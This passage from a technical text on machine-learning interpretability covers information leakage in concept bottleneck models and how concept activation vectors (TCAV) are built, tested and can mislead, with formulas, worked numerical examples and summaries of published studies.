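In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75% of the training images in a dSprites task a background shade that depended on the image's class. A model trained on these images predicted the concepts in normal images about as accurately as a model trained without the shades. It was much worse at predicting the class, even though the concepts fully determine it, and its OIS and NIS were both higher. This is probably because its concept outputs also encoded the background, and the task predictor had come to depend on it. Both scores can detect the background only through the information it carries about the labelled concepts.

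Smaller networks were also less pure. When the researchers shrank the concept predictor or the task predictor, the OIS rose and concept accuracy fell, especially with a smaller concept predictor. Some of this rise may not be leakage, since the OIS also counts lost information about a concept as impurity.

The researchers then compared methods that used different amounts of labelling, and found that supervision alone does not guarantee purity. Bottleneck models had the purest representations, but concept whitening, which also trains on concept labels, was at least as impure as methods without any labels. Concept whitening rotates a layer so that each labelled concept lines up with one axis, and removes the correlations between axes. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that removing correlations does not prevent leakage, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.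 Among VAEs, those trained without labels were purer than those trained with weak supervision by the OIS, but less pure by the NIS.

### Interventions that make predictions worse

One advantage of a bottleneck model is that users can correct it. A radiologist who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can set that concept to its true value, and the model recalculates its prediction. This is called a concept intervention. Leakage can cause an intervention to make the prediction worse, because replacing the predicted value with 1 also removes any extra information that the task predictor was using from it.

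Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two bottleneck models on dSprites with similar concept and task accuracy. One limited its concept outputs to values between 0 and 1, while the other used unlimited raw outputs. Correcting randomly chosen concepts raised the first model's task accuracy and lowered the second's, and the second had higher impurity scores (OIS and NIS). Raw outputs have no natural value for "present", so the researchers had corrected each one by setting it to its 5th or 95th percentile. To check whether this method caused the drop in accuracy, they compared two raw-output models with task predictors of different sizes. Corrections helped the model with the larger predictor and harmed the other, which had the higher impurity scores.

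Leakage can do great damage even when a model predicts both the concepts and the task almost perfectly. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two such models on 3dshapes that differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. When they set all concepts to their true values, one model's task accuracy stayed high and the other's fell to about 33%.

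### Measuring leaked information directly

Parisini and colleagues object to the 2023 scores for several reasons. The OIS ignores leakage about the task, which they found to be the more common kind. Its value also varies widely when they repeat the calculation on the same model, because each calculation trains a new network for every ordered pair of concepts, or 12,432 networks for the 112 concepts of CUB. The OIS is clearly above zero even for "hard" models, which use independent training and round each concept to 0 or 1 before predicting the task. The NIS is very high for these models and tends to be lower for models that respond badly to interventions.

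Hard models can leak slightly, contrary to the assumption behind the objection about them. If a hard model sometimes mistakes a 9 for a 4, its answer "is a 4" leaves some chance that the digit is odd. But independent training does not reward such mistakes, so a good leakage score should still be close to zero.

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores based on mutual information. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much the predicted concept ĉᵢ and the true label cᵢ reveal about the task y:

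CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

If the task has an entropy of 1 bit, the true label carries 0.2 bits about it and the predicted concept carries 0.5 bits, the CTL is 0.3. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much their labels do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The evaluator averages CTL over concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts. It estimates the information in both scores from the distances between neighbouring examples, so it doesn't need to train probes. Setting negative values to zero prevents a badly learned concept from counting as a leaky one, but it can also hide leakage. If a predicted concept loses 0.1 bits that its label carries about the task but gains 0.1 bits from the background, its CTL is zero.

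For hard models, both scores were close to zero. For other models, Parisini and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy lost after correcting all concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for OIS. CTL did better than OIS on every dataset. They report the same for ICL, but in their results OIS is slightly ahead of ICL on three of the eight.

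The new scores also helped identify causes of leakage. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and raw outputs leaked more than outputs between 0 and 1. Removing some of the concepts needed for the task increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear task predictor for a nonlinear task increased leakage in 7 of 9.

A model can respond well to interventions and still have leakage. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and are often trained with interventions. Parisini and colleagues found that leakier models of this type could respond better to interventions, because an intervention selects a vector that itself contains information about the task. CTL is also unsuitable for these vectors, because errors in mutual information estimates depend on the number of dimensions, and subtracting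 a one-number label's information from a vector's would therefore be misleading.

### Reading a low or high leakage score

A low leakage score can be misleading if the model doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL for four types of model. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, a probabilistic one 0.108, and a model called ECBM 0.002. ECBM predicts the task from the image, so its low score doesn't measure whether its predictions follow from the concepts. An evaluator should first check that all the information reaching the task predictor passes through the representations being scored.

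The choice of probe also affects the measurement. For the OIS, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues got stable results on dSprites once the probe had at least 32 hidden units. But a probe can give stable results without finding all the information, as the hidden decimals show. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports synthetic experiments in which the choice of classifier affected the stability of another information-based measure. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable.

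*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a check that needs no such probe. The whole model is retrained after shuffling the concept labels among the examples, so that they contain no information about the image or the task. Any task accuracy above chance (10% for ten equally common classes) is then due to leakage. This extends the idea behind the digit experiment to any set of concepts. The check tests whether an architecture and training method can leak, but the model trained on the real labels may leak a different amount.

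Any score that compares representations with labels also requires matching each label to a representation. Bottleneck models fix this matching in advance. For methods that discover concepts without labels, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues match the concept-representation pair with the highest AUC, remove both, and repeat. If a method spreads one concept over two representations, only one of them gets the label. The impurity measured by the OIS may then really be a lack of completeness.

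### When the missing information is useful

Leakage scores penalise all information beyond the labels, even when the task needs it. In an extreme case from *CBM-Bench*, PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a predictor given the true concepts reaches about 12% task accuracy. Hard models had almost no leakage and reached 9% to 10%. Models with continuous outputs or concept vectors reached 71% to 75%. Most of these models' accuracy must come from information beyond the labels, even though nearly all their concept predictions were correct.

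Espinosa Zarlenga, the lead author on the 2023 scores, now argues that such leakage is harmless, or "benign", under two conditions (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). The representation must keep the task information that the concept labels lack, and the information about each labelled concept must stay in the part that an intervention changes. Training can encourage this with a penalty for task errors made after all labelled concepts are set to their true values.

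Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on CUB with only 22 labelled concepts. With this penalty, a model with 500 additional unlabelled outputs reached 73.3% task accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without those outputs. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. They also shared an average of 4.3 of the five outputs with the largest weights for each species, close to the 4.5 shared by two independently trained models with different random seeds. When the model with additional outputs was trained without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

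The results show that a leaky model can use its labelled concepts sensibly and respond well to corrections, but not that its explanations are equally complete. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions if important concepts are missing. No model can fully explain the correct answer in that case, but a hard model's own prediction, even a wrong one, depends only on its listed concepts. A user of the leaky model cannot inspect the information that raises its accuracy by 26 percentage points.

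In practice, users also correct only a few concepts at a time. Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that these partial corrections can increase the error by any amount, even if a model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first. The task predictor learns from particular combinations of predicted concepts and unlabelled information. Correcting a concept while leaving the rest unchanged can create a combination that never occurred in training.

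They tested this on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average task error, so an evaluator who corrected them all at once would miss any harm from the intermediate steps. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was above its starting value at some point. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, reduced this share to 51.4% with almost no change in task accuracy. These percentages count even tiny increases, and the harm was usually small. On average, the largest increase in the task loss was 0.0054 with the first penalty alone and 0.0004 with both.

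## Building and testing a concept activation vector

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) let a researcher look for a concept in a trained network, often with only a few dozen example images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a test called TCAV (testing with CAVs), which estimates whether the network's output for a class, such as zebra, responds to a concept, such as stripes.

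### The procedure

Let f(x) be the activations that an image x produces at a chosen layer. Let hₖ be the rest of the network, which maps those activations to the logit for class k (the output before conversion to a probability).

1. Collect images that show the concept, and counterexamples, usually random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record f(x) for each image as one long list of numbers.
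3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts "concept" whenever v · f(x) + b > 0.
4. Scale v to length 1. This is the CAV. It is the normal vector of the classifier's boundary, meaning that it stands at right angles to it, and it points to the concept's side.
5. For each image of class k, compute the directional derivative, also called the sensitivity:

 S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [hₖ(f(x) + εv) − hₖ(f(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v.

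 The gradient ∇hₖ lists how fast the class output changes with each activation, so S(x) is how fast it changes when the activations move in the concept's direction.
6. Count the positive sensitivities:

The TCAV score is the fraction of class-k images for which S(x) > 0. Repeating the procedure from the start with new random photographs tests whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and they average (2, 1) for the concept images and (0, 0) for the random images. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 1). This difference is a common substitute for the classifier in step 3. The table uses the unscaled direction because scaling it to length 1 would not change any signs.

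| Class image | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| C | (−0.2, 0.3) | −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the concept mostly raises the class output, a score near 0 means it mostly lowers it, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. A network can still respond strongly to the concept when the score is 0.5, as this one does in images A and D, in opposite directions. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it doesn't reflect their average size of 0.35. Image C's sensitivity is so close to zero that a slightly different vector, (2, 1.4), would raise the score to 0.75, which is one reason scores can be unstable.

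### Two questions and a significance test

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the classifier's accuracy, which tests whether the network encodes the concept at this layer, from the TCAV score, which tests whether the prediction is sensitive to it. If the accuracy is high and the score is neutral, the network encodes the concept but the class output doesn't respond consistently to it. If the accuracy is near chance, the vector doesn't represent the concept, so even a score of 1 is meaningless.

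The classifier's accuracy has to be measured on images it wasn't trained on. With 120 images and 200,000 activations, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets perfectly, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on a held-out set one third the size of the training set.

The score also needs a safeguard, because any two sets of images produce some vector. Suppose the gradients of all the zebra images are nearly parallel. A meaningless vector will then score close to 0 or close to 1, each about half the time, so one high score proves little. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 vectors, each against a new random set, and used a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores:

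t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation over n runs. They also halved the significance threshold to allow for two hypotheses (a Bonferroni correction). In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this test threw out a "dotted" vector that had scored high for zebras at one layer.

With 500 runs, however, trivial effects can also be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, a mean of 0.52 gives t ≈ 3, which is significant although the concept has almost no consistent influence. The mean and spread should therefore be reported with the test result. The runs also share the same concept images, so an unrepresentative set affects every run. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumed baseline of 0.5 with the mean score of vectors trained on random images alone.

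### Choosing the images and the layer

Random counterexamples are easy to collect and work for any concept, but they can be too varied for a subtle one. Nicolson and colleagues looked for medical concepts, such as irregular streaks, in a network that detects melanoma. With 70 images per concept and random counterexamples, the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. With counterexamples that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, which is still weak. Classifiers for simple features that could mislead the network, such as a ruler in the photograph, were 80% to 90% accurate.

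A relative CAV uses related concepts as negative examples. To get a vector for stripes, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, so that the vector excludes what all textures have in common. This suits fine distinctions, such as brown versus black hair, but the score then only compares the concepts. With just two concepts, swapping their roles reverses the vector, so the two scores add up to 1 (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero). One of the concepts will therefore score at least 0.5 even if neither matters much to the class.

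The best layer depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people improved in later layers. Later layers also influence the output more directly. But good accuracy isn't enough to choose a layer. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic pictures of shapes and could detect the shape concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. They recommend testing several layers.

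Using 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered more than other concepts for the class "dumbbell". This fits an earlier visualisation in which a network's picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples for three networks and recommend at least 60 per concept. Many researchers have fewer, since a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50. Random images are much easier to get. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) advise using one large random set for a stable vector, and several runs with smaller random sets for a stable score.

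### A classifier or a difference of means

Two newer methods skip the classifier. PatternCAV subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images:

v = μ_c − μ_r.

FastCAV subtracts the average of all the images together. With n_c concept images and n_r random ones, this gives

v = μ_c − μ_all = [n_r / (n_c + n_r)] × (μ_c − μ_r),

which has the same direction. After scaling to length 1, the two methods produce the same vector.

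A classifier can produce a different one, because its purpose is to separate the two sets as well as possible. The formula for a standard linear classifier, the Fisher discriminant, makes the difference visible:

v ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r),

where Σ describes how the activations vary and correlate within each set. If they are uncorrelated and all vary equally, Σ has no effect on the direction and the methods agree. Otherwise Σ⁻¹ usually turns the vector away from the difference of means.

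In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example from brain measurements in which a linear classifier puts more weight on an uninformative channel than on an informative one. Two conditions have average readings of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) on two channels, so only channel 1 distinguishes them. The noise has variance 1.02 on channel 1 and 0.15 on channel 2, with covariance −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1.

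The classifier uses channel 2 to cancel noise. When channel 1 is too high by chance, channel 2 tends to be too low. In the sum x₁ + 2x₂, the gap between the conditions is still 3, but the noise variance falls from 1.02 to

1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42.

These weights are right for telling the conditions apart, but they point 63 degrees away from the direction in which the conditions actually differ.

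The difference between the two vectors can reverse a TCAV result. Let the two conditions be "concept" and "no concept", and let every class image have the gradient (1, −1). The difference of means points along (1, 0), so every sensitivity is 1 and the score is 1. The classifier's vector (1, 2) gives every image a sensitivity of 1 − 2 = −1, so the score is 0.

Changing the scale of one activation can also change the direction of a classifier's vector. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), who proposed PatternCAV, prove that multiplying one activation by ten multiplies its entry in the difference of means by ten but divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by ten. Rescaling all activations to a common range reduces the problem, but researchers often skip this step.

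To test the methods on trained networks, Pahde and colleagues added concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They defined a concept's true direction as the change in activations when the concept is added to an image. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the classifier's vector was. The definition favours their method because it is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. It is still a sensible target for TCAV, which is meant to measure the effect of strengthening a concept.

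The researchers also computed TCAV scores for synthetic birds in ten classes. A single body part defined each class and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use that part. They measured how far each score was from 0.5. The difference of means reached the maximum distance on all three networks, but the classifiers fell short on two. This measure cannot detect a wrong sign, because scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5.

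Speed is another argument for the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues found it 46 times faster on average than a support vector machine (SVM), the usual classifier for CAVs. On the seven networks where both methods finished, their accuracies differed by at most three percentage points, and the difference of means was more accurate on six. The two methods' vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees.

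Pahde and colleagues found that classifiers separated the sets better than the difference of means did, and they suggest keeping classifiers for detecting whether a concept is present. For TCAV, the difference of means is the better default, but it removes only noise unrelated to the concept label. If most of the striped photographs show animals outdoors and the random ones don't, the vector will also include "animal" and "outdoors".

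### Concepts without a single direction

Sometimes no single direction fits a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, imagine a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the four classes sit at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. Striped and plain animals then occupy different corners, and a straight line can separate any two classes from each other, but no straight line can put both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other.

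They therefore use a classifier with curved boundaries (a kernel SVM) and represent the concept by a region of the activation space. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside this region. They compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class that has the concept according to human labels:

| Dataset | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
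| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB bird photographs | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR captures the link between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. The comparison favours TCAR, though, because its score uses no gradient and so doesn't measure a concept's effect on the prediction. If every crow has black wings but the network recognises crows by their beaks, TCAR can correctly be 1 while the "crow" output is insensitive to wing colour. The concepts were also closely tied to the classes, and a network can do well on CUB's voted labels just by recognising the species. Regions are useful for finding out whether a network encodes a concept, but they can't replace the sensitivity test.

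### How the original paper validated the method

Kim and colleagues first checked by eye whether the vectors matched their names. They sorted new images by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV. Sorting pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector put pinstripes at the top, which suggests that the vector had encoded clothing. Sorting neckties by a "model women" vector put women wearing neckties at the top. They also used activation maximisation, which starts from a random image and repeatedly changes it to activate the vector as strongly as possible. The vectors for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies produced recognisable patterns. These checks can expose a badly wrong vector, but they have no numerical standard for success.

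One medical network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and its sensitivity to these aneurysms is a plausible cause.

The strongest test was a controlled experiment in which the researchers knew approximately what each network relied on. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption naming the class into each one. In a fraction p of the images, they replaced the correct caption with a random word, such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each with a different value of p between 0 and 1.

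A network trained on captioned photographs could learn to classify them by the caption, the object, or both. To find out which, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the object, and if accuracy dropped, it had relied on the caption. They then built two CAVs for each class, one from its photographs and one from images of its captions in which all other pixels were shuffled.

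For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and all four had high TCAV scores for the object. For cucumbers, reliance on the object varied. As the noise level rose, so did accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the object. The scores thus followed a change in what the networks had learned, and the checks by eye could not have established this.

The evidence is limited to four networks and the two classes the paper reports in detail. The reference is imperfect because a network that can use either cue will stay accurate without captions even if it also responds to them. The object concept was also an easy one, since a vector built from photographs of cabs probably lies close to the direction the network uses for the class "cab". Success here therefore doesn't guarantee success with a concept such as "striped", which is only one part of a class.

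Kim and colleagues used the same networks to study saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. They recruited 50 people on Mechanical Turk to judge the networks with 0% and 100% noise, using two types of map. Each person judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, they saw four images with their maps, rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

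The participants identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For cabs at 0% noise, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied mainly on the object. They evidently couldn't tell from the maps what these networks used. But they never saw any TCAV scores, so the study doesn't establish that people would have understood those better.

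## How concept activation vectors mislead and how to check them

### Scores that change from run to run

A researcher who repeats a TCAV analysis with new random photographs may get a score of 0.7 one time and 0.5 the next, because each set of random photographs gives a slightly different vector even when the network and concept images stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that a CAV's variance (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on images, tables, text and image-text models, with N between 10 and 300.

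Their result treats the concept images as fixed, but those are a sample too. For a difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues' variance formula adds one term for each set of images. If both sets are equally variable, 50 concept images and 50 random ones give a variance proportional to 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Using 5,000 random photographs instead reduces this only to 0.0202, about half. Almost all the remaining variance comes from the sampling of concept images, which repeated runs with the same concept images cannot measure.

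A more stable vector doesn't always give a more stable score, either. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same as N grew, because the score counts signs. The four-image example shows how this happens when the direction shifts slightly, from (2, 1) to (1.8, 1.3):

| Class image | Gradient | Sensitivity along (2, 1) | Sensitivity along (1.8, 1.3) |
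|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | (−0.2, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.5 |

Only image C changes sign, but the score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Let an image's true sensitivity be m, and let its estimate have a standard deviation of σ/√N. The estimate has the right sign with probability Φ(√N |m| / σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If m is 2% of σ, the sign is right 58% of the time with 100 examples and 98% of the time with 10,000. If m is zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative for any N.

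Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. They divide the sensitivity Sᵢ of image i by its standard deviation τᵢ over repeated draws of the example images, and average over the n class images:

smoothed score = (1/n) Σ Φ(κ Sᵢ / τᵢ).

The value of τᵢ comes from τᵢ² = gᵢᵀ Σ_v gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for image i and Σ_v is the covariance matrix of the vector, estimated once for all images. The parameter κ sets how steeply a vote moves from 0 to 1. A very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score, and a κ near zero makes every vote close to 0.5.

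They recommend two values. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming Gaussian noise and no prior preference for any value. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score equals the one a researcher would get by splitting the examples into s batches, training one CAV on each, and averaging the s ordinary scores. If the two entries of the vector in the example have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the scores are:

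| Score | Along (2, 1) | Along (1.8, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Smoothed, κ = 1 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Smoothed, κ = 0.5 (matches five batches) | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Splitting the examples across several vectors is standard practice, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for stable scores because averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s. Schnoor and colleagues object that each vector then uses fewer examples, and the extra noise moves the expected score towards 0.5. Suppose a sensitivity comes out positive 98% of the time when one vector uses every example. With five vectors that each use a fifth of the examples, it comes out positive Φ(2/√5), or about 81%, of the time. A single vector with the matching κ has the same expected score and, in their Gaussian model, no larger variance. For an image with zero true sensitivity, the variance is about a third lower.

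The two recommendations are compatible because Wenkmann and Garreau compared averaging with a single ordinary score, while Schnoor and colleagues compared averaging with a smoothed score. Averaging still helps anyone who reports the ordinary score.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the smoothed scores on CUB with ten attributes, ten species and three networks. They drew new example images 250 times at each sample size (40, 160 and 400). The ordinary score always varied most, and the smoothed score that matches five batches varied least. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so its main benefit is to stop borderline results from looking certain.

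The same experiment shows that smoothing can't remove the influence of species. Some species have an attribute more often than others, so a vector that separates all photographs with the attribute from all those without it also reflects the mix of species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second reference vector by comparing photographs within each species and averaging the differences. The two reference vectors could give considerably different scores. Measured against the second one, the error of some smoothed scores even rose slightly with more examples, because with less noise the scores more closely reflected the direction influenced by species.

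### Disagreement between layers

Nicolson and colleagues studied three other ways in which CAVs mislead. For each, they took as their null hypothesis that the problem does not occur, then looked for evidence against it. Much of the evidence comes from Elements, their synthetic dataset, in which each image contains four objects with a chosen colour, shape and texture. Combinations of these properties define the classes, such as "striped triangles", so the researchers know which concepts an accurate network needs.

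One null hypothesis is that concept vectors are consistent across layers. Let F turn the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one. Vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if

F(a + v₁) = F(a) + v₂ for every a.

ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces negative values with zero, breaks this rule. If v₁ = 2, adding it to an activation of 3 raises the later value from 3 to 5, but adding it to an activation of −1 raises the later value only from 0 to 1, so no single v₂ fits both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the rule holds only if F is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats with period v₁, which is unlikely in a real network. In ResNet-50, the "striped" vectors of neighbouring layers matched better than vectors from random images did, but even a vector optimised to match did not match exactly.

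Vectors from different layers therefore test different versions of a concept, and their scores can conflict, as they did for "cross" in Elements. The classifiers for "striped" in ResNet-50 were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested, but only a late layer indicated that stripes raise the output for tigers and leopards. To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues computed

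layer consistency = |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of layers whose score lies above the average score of random vectors. Full agreement gives 1, an even split gives 0, and three layers against one gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. However, 23% of the results on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower.

A different problem affects the last layers of many image networks, which are followed only by averaging and a linear step. The gradient at these layers is the same for every image, so all sensitivities have the same sign and the TCAV score has to be exactly 0 or 1. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers*, ran the TCAV tool from the Captum software library with its default settings, and 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. Such a score can be mistaken for agreement among the class images, although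 it reflects only the one gradient they share. Nicolson and colleagues exclude these layers.

*GCAV* (2025) handles conflicts between the remaining layers by merging their vectors into one, which made the scores in GoogLeNet much steadier. But steadiness produced by merging isn't independent evidence, and the original disagreement may be informative, so the report should also include the separate scores.

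Testing a concept vector on a class that obviously depends on the concept can help to choose between layers. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested a "dog" vector on all 1,000 ImageNet classes in ResNet-50. Moving along the vector raised the output about 70% of the time for dog breeds and close to 50% of the time for most other classes. At several late layers the dog breeds did not stand out, so a "dog" vector from one of those layers is hard to trust.

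### Vectors that include other concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept activation vector (CAV) for concept 1 entangled with concept 2 if every image with concept 2 has a larger projection onto the vector than every image without concept 2. Their null hypothesis is that a CAV represents only the concept it is labeled with.

They tested this with three versions of Elements and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity:

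| Link between red and triangles in the data | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|
| None | No positive similarity |
| Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| Everything red is a triangle and every triangle is red | Close to the similarity between two "red" vectors |

Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities. A "red" vector thus also means "not blue" and "not green".

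The link also affected the TCAV scores. When the data had no link, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, red scored high as well. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading, because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly and so probably didn't use red.

That inference is weaker than it looks because red guarantees a triangle in this version of the data, so a network could use red as extra evidence and still recognise triangles of other colours. Showing the network red striped squares would settle whether it does. If its output for "striped triangles" rises, the high score for red is correct.

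The choice of counterexamples can also create similarity between vectors. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, but when Nicolson and colleagues used the expert-labelled counterexamples for their melanoma network, the vectors for these two concepts were more similar to each other (0.11) than to any other concept's vector. They suspect that the shared counterexamples caused this, and the pattern disappeared with random counterexamples. Geometry alone can produce such similarity. If the average activations for "regular", "irregular" and "absent" are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. Both difference-of-means vectors start at the "absent" average, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their similarity is 0.5, even if the two concepts have nothing in common.

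The TCAV scores of these medical vectors did not reveal a problem. Many were consistent across layers, and the irregular structures scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that nobody could interpret the scores, because the classifiers were inaccurate with one kind of counterexample and the similarities between vectors made no sense with the other. Before looking at any scores, they advise checking similarities that one can predict, such as low similarity between opposite concepts.

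### Forcing correlated concepts apart

In CelebA, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so their vectors point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train the vectors for all concepts together and penalise any that are not at right angles (orthogonal). For vectors of length 1, their loss is

loss = (error of the individual vectors) + α Σ cos²(vᵢ, vⱼ),

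where the sum runs over all pairs of different concepts. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.6 add 0.36 to the sum each time the pair appears, and orthogonal vectors add nothing.

On CelebA and on synthetic birds, the vectors became almost or completely orthogonal within 300 rounds of training, and the average AUROC for detecting the concepts fell only slightly. With a well-chosen α, it rose a little. The change differed between concepts, with "pale skin" gaining the most and "young" losing the most.

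Erogullari and colleagues also tried the vectors on two practical tasks. In the first, they added neckties to portraits by moving an image generator's internal code along the "necktie" vector. The ordinary vector also added moustaches and glasses, but the orthogonal one did not in the examples shown. In the second, they stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the rest, so that a network would learn to rely on the stamp. They also put a white box on half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the others. They then removed the "timestamp" direction from the network's activations. Using the ordinary vector for this barely improved accuracy on stamped photographs and lowered it on clean ones. Using the orthogonal vector gave good accuracy on both.

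However, the method works best for unrelated concepts, as a timestamp and a white box are by design. Nicolson and colleagues point out that some concepts, such as blue and the sky, are inherently linked and should not be treated as independent. Beards and moustaches are both facial hair, so a network may represent them with partly shared activations. Forcing their vectors apart would then make both wrong.

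Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) for beards and (0.6, 0.8) for moustaches, which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A correction that makes them orthogonal by turning each about 18 degrees away from the other changes the beard vector to (0.95, −0.32). For a class image with the gradient (0.2, 1), the sensitivity to beards then changes sign, from 0.2 to −0.13.

AUROC can't show which vector is right, because the test photographs contain the same correlations, so a beard vector that partly detects neckties scores higher for it. Recomputing the vectors on a balanced set of images, with bearded and beard-free men, each with and without neckties, is more informative. If the similarity between the beard and necktie vectors disappears, it came from the choice of images, and no further correction is needed. If it remains, the network probably links the two concepts itself, and making the vectors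 orthogonal would hide that link. Erogullari and colleagues let the user set a different penalty for chosen pairs, so related concepts can be spared, but someone has to decide which concepts are related.

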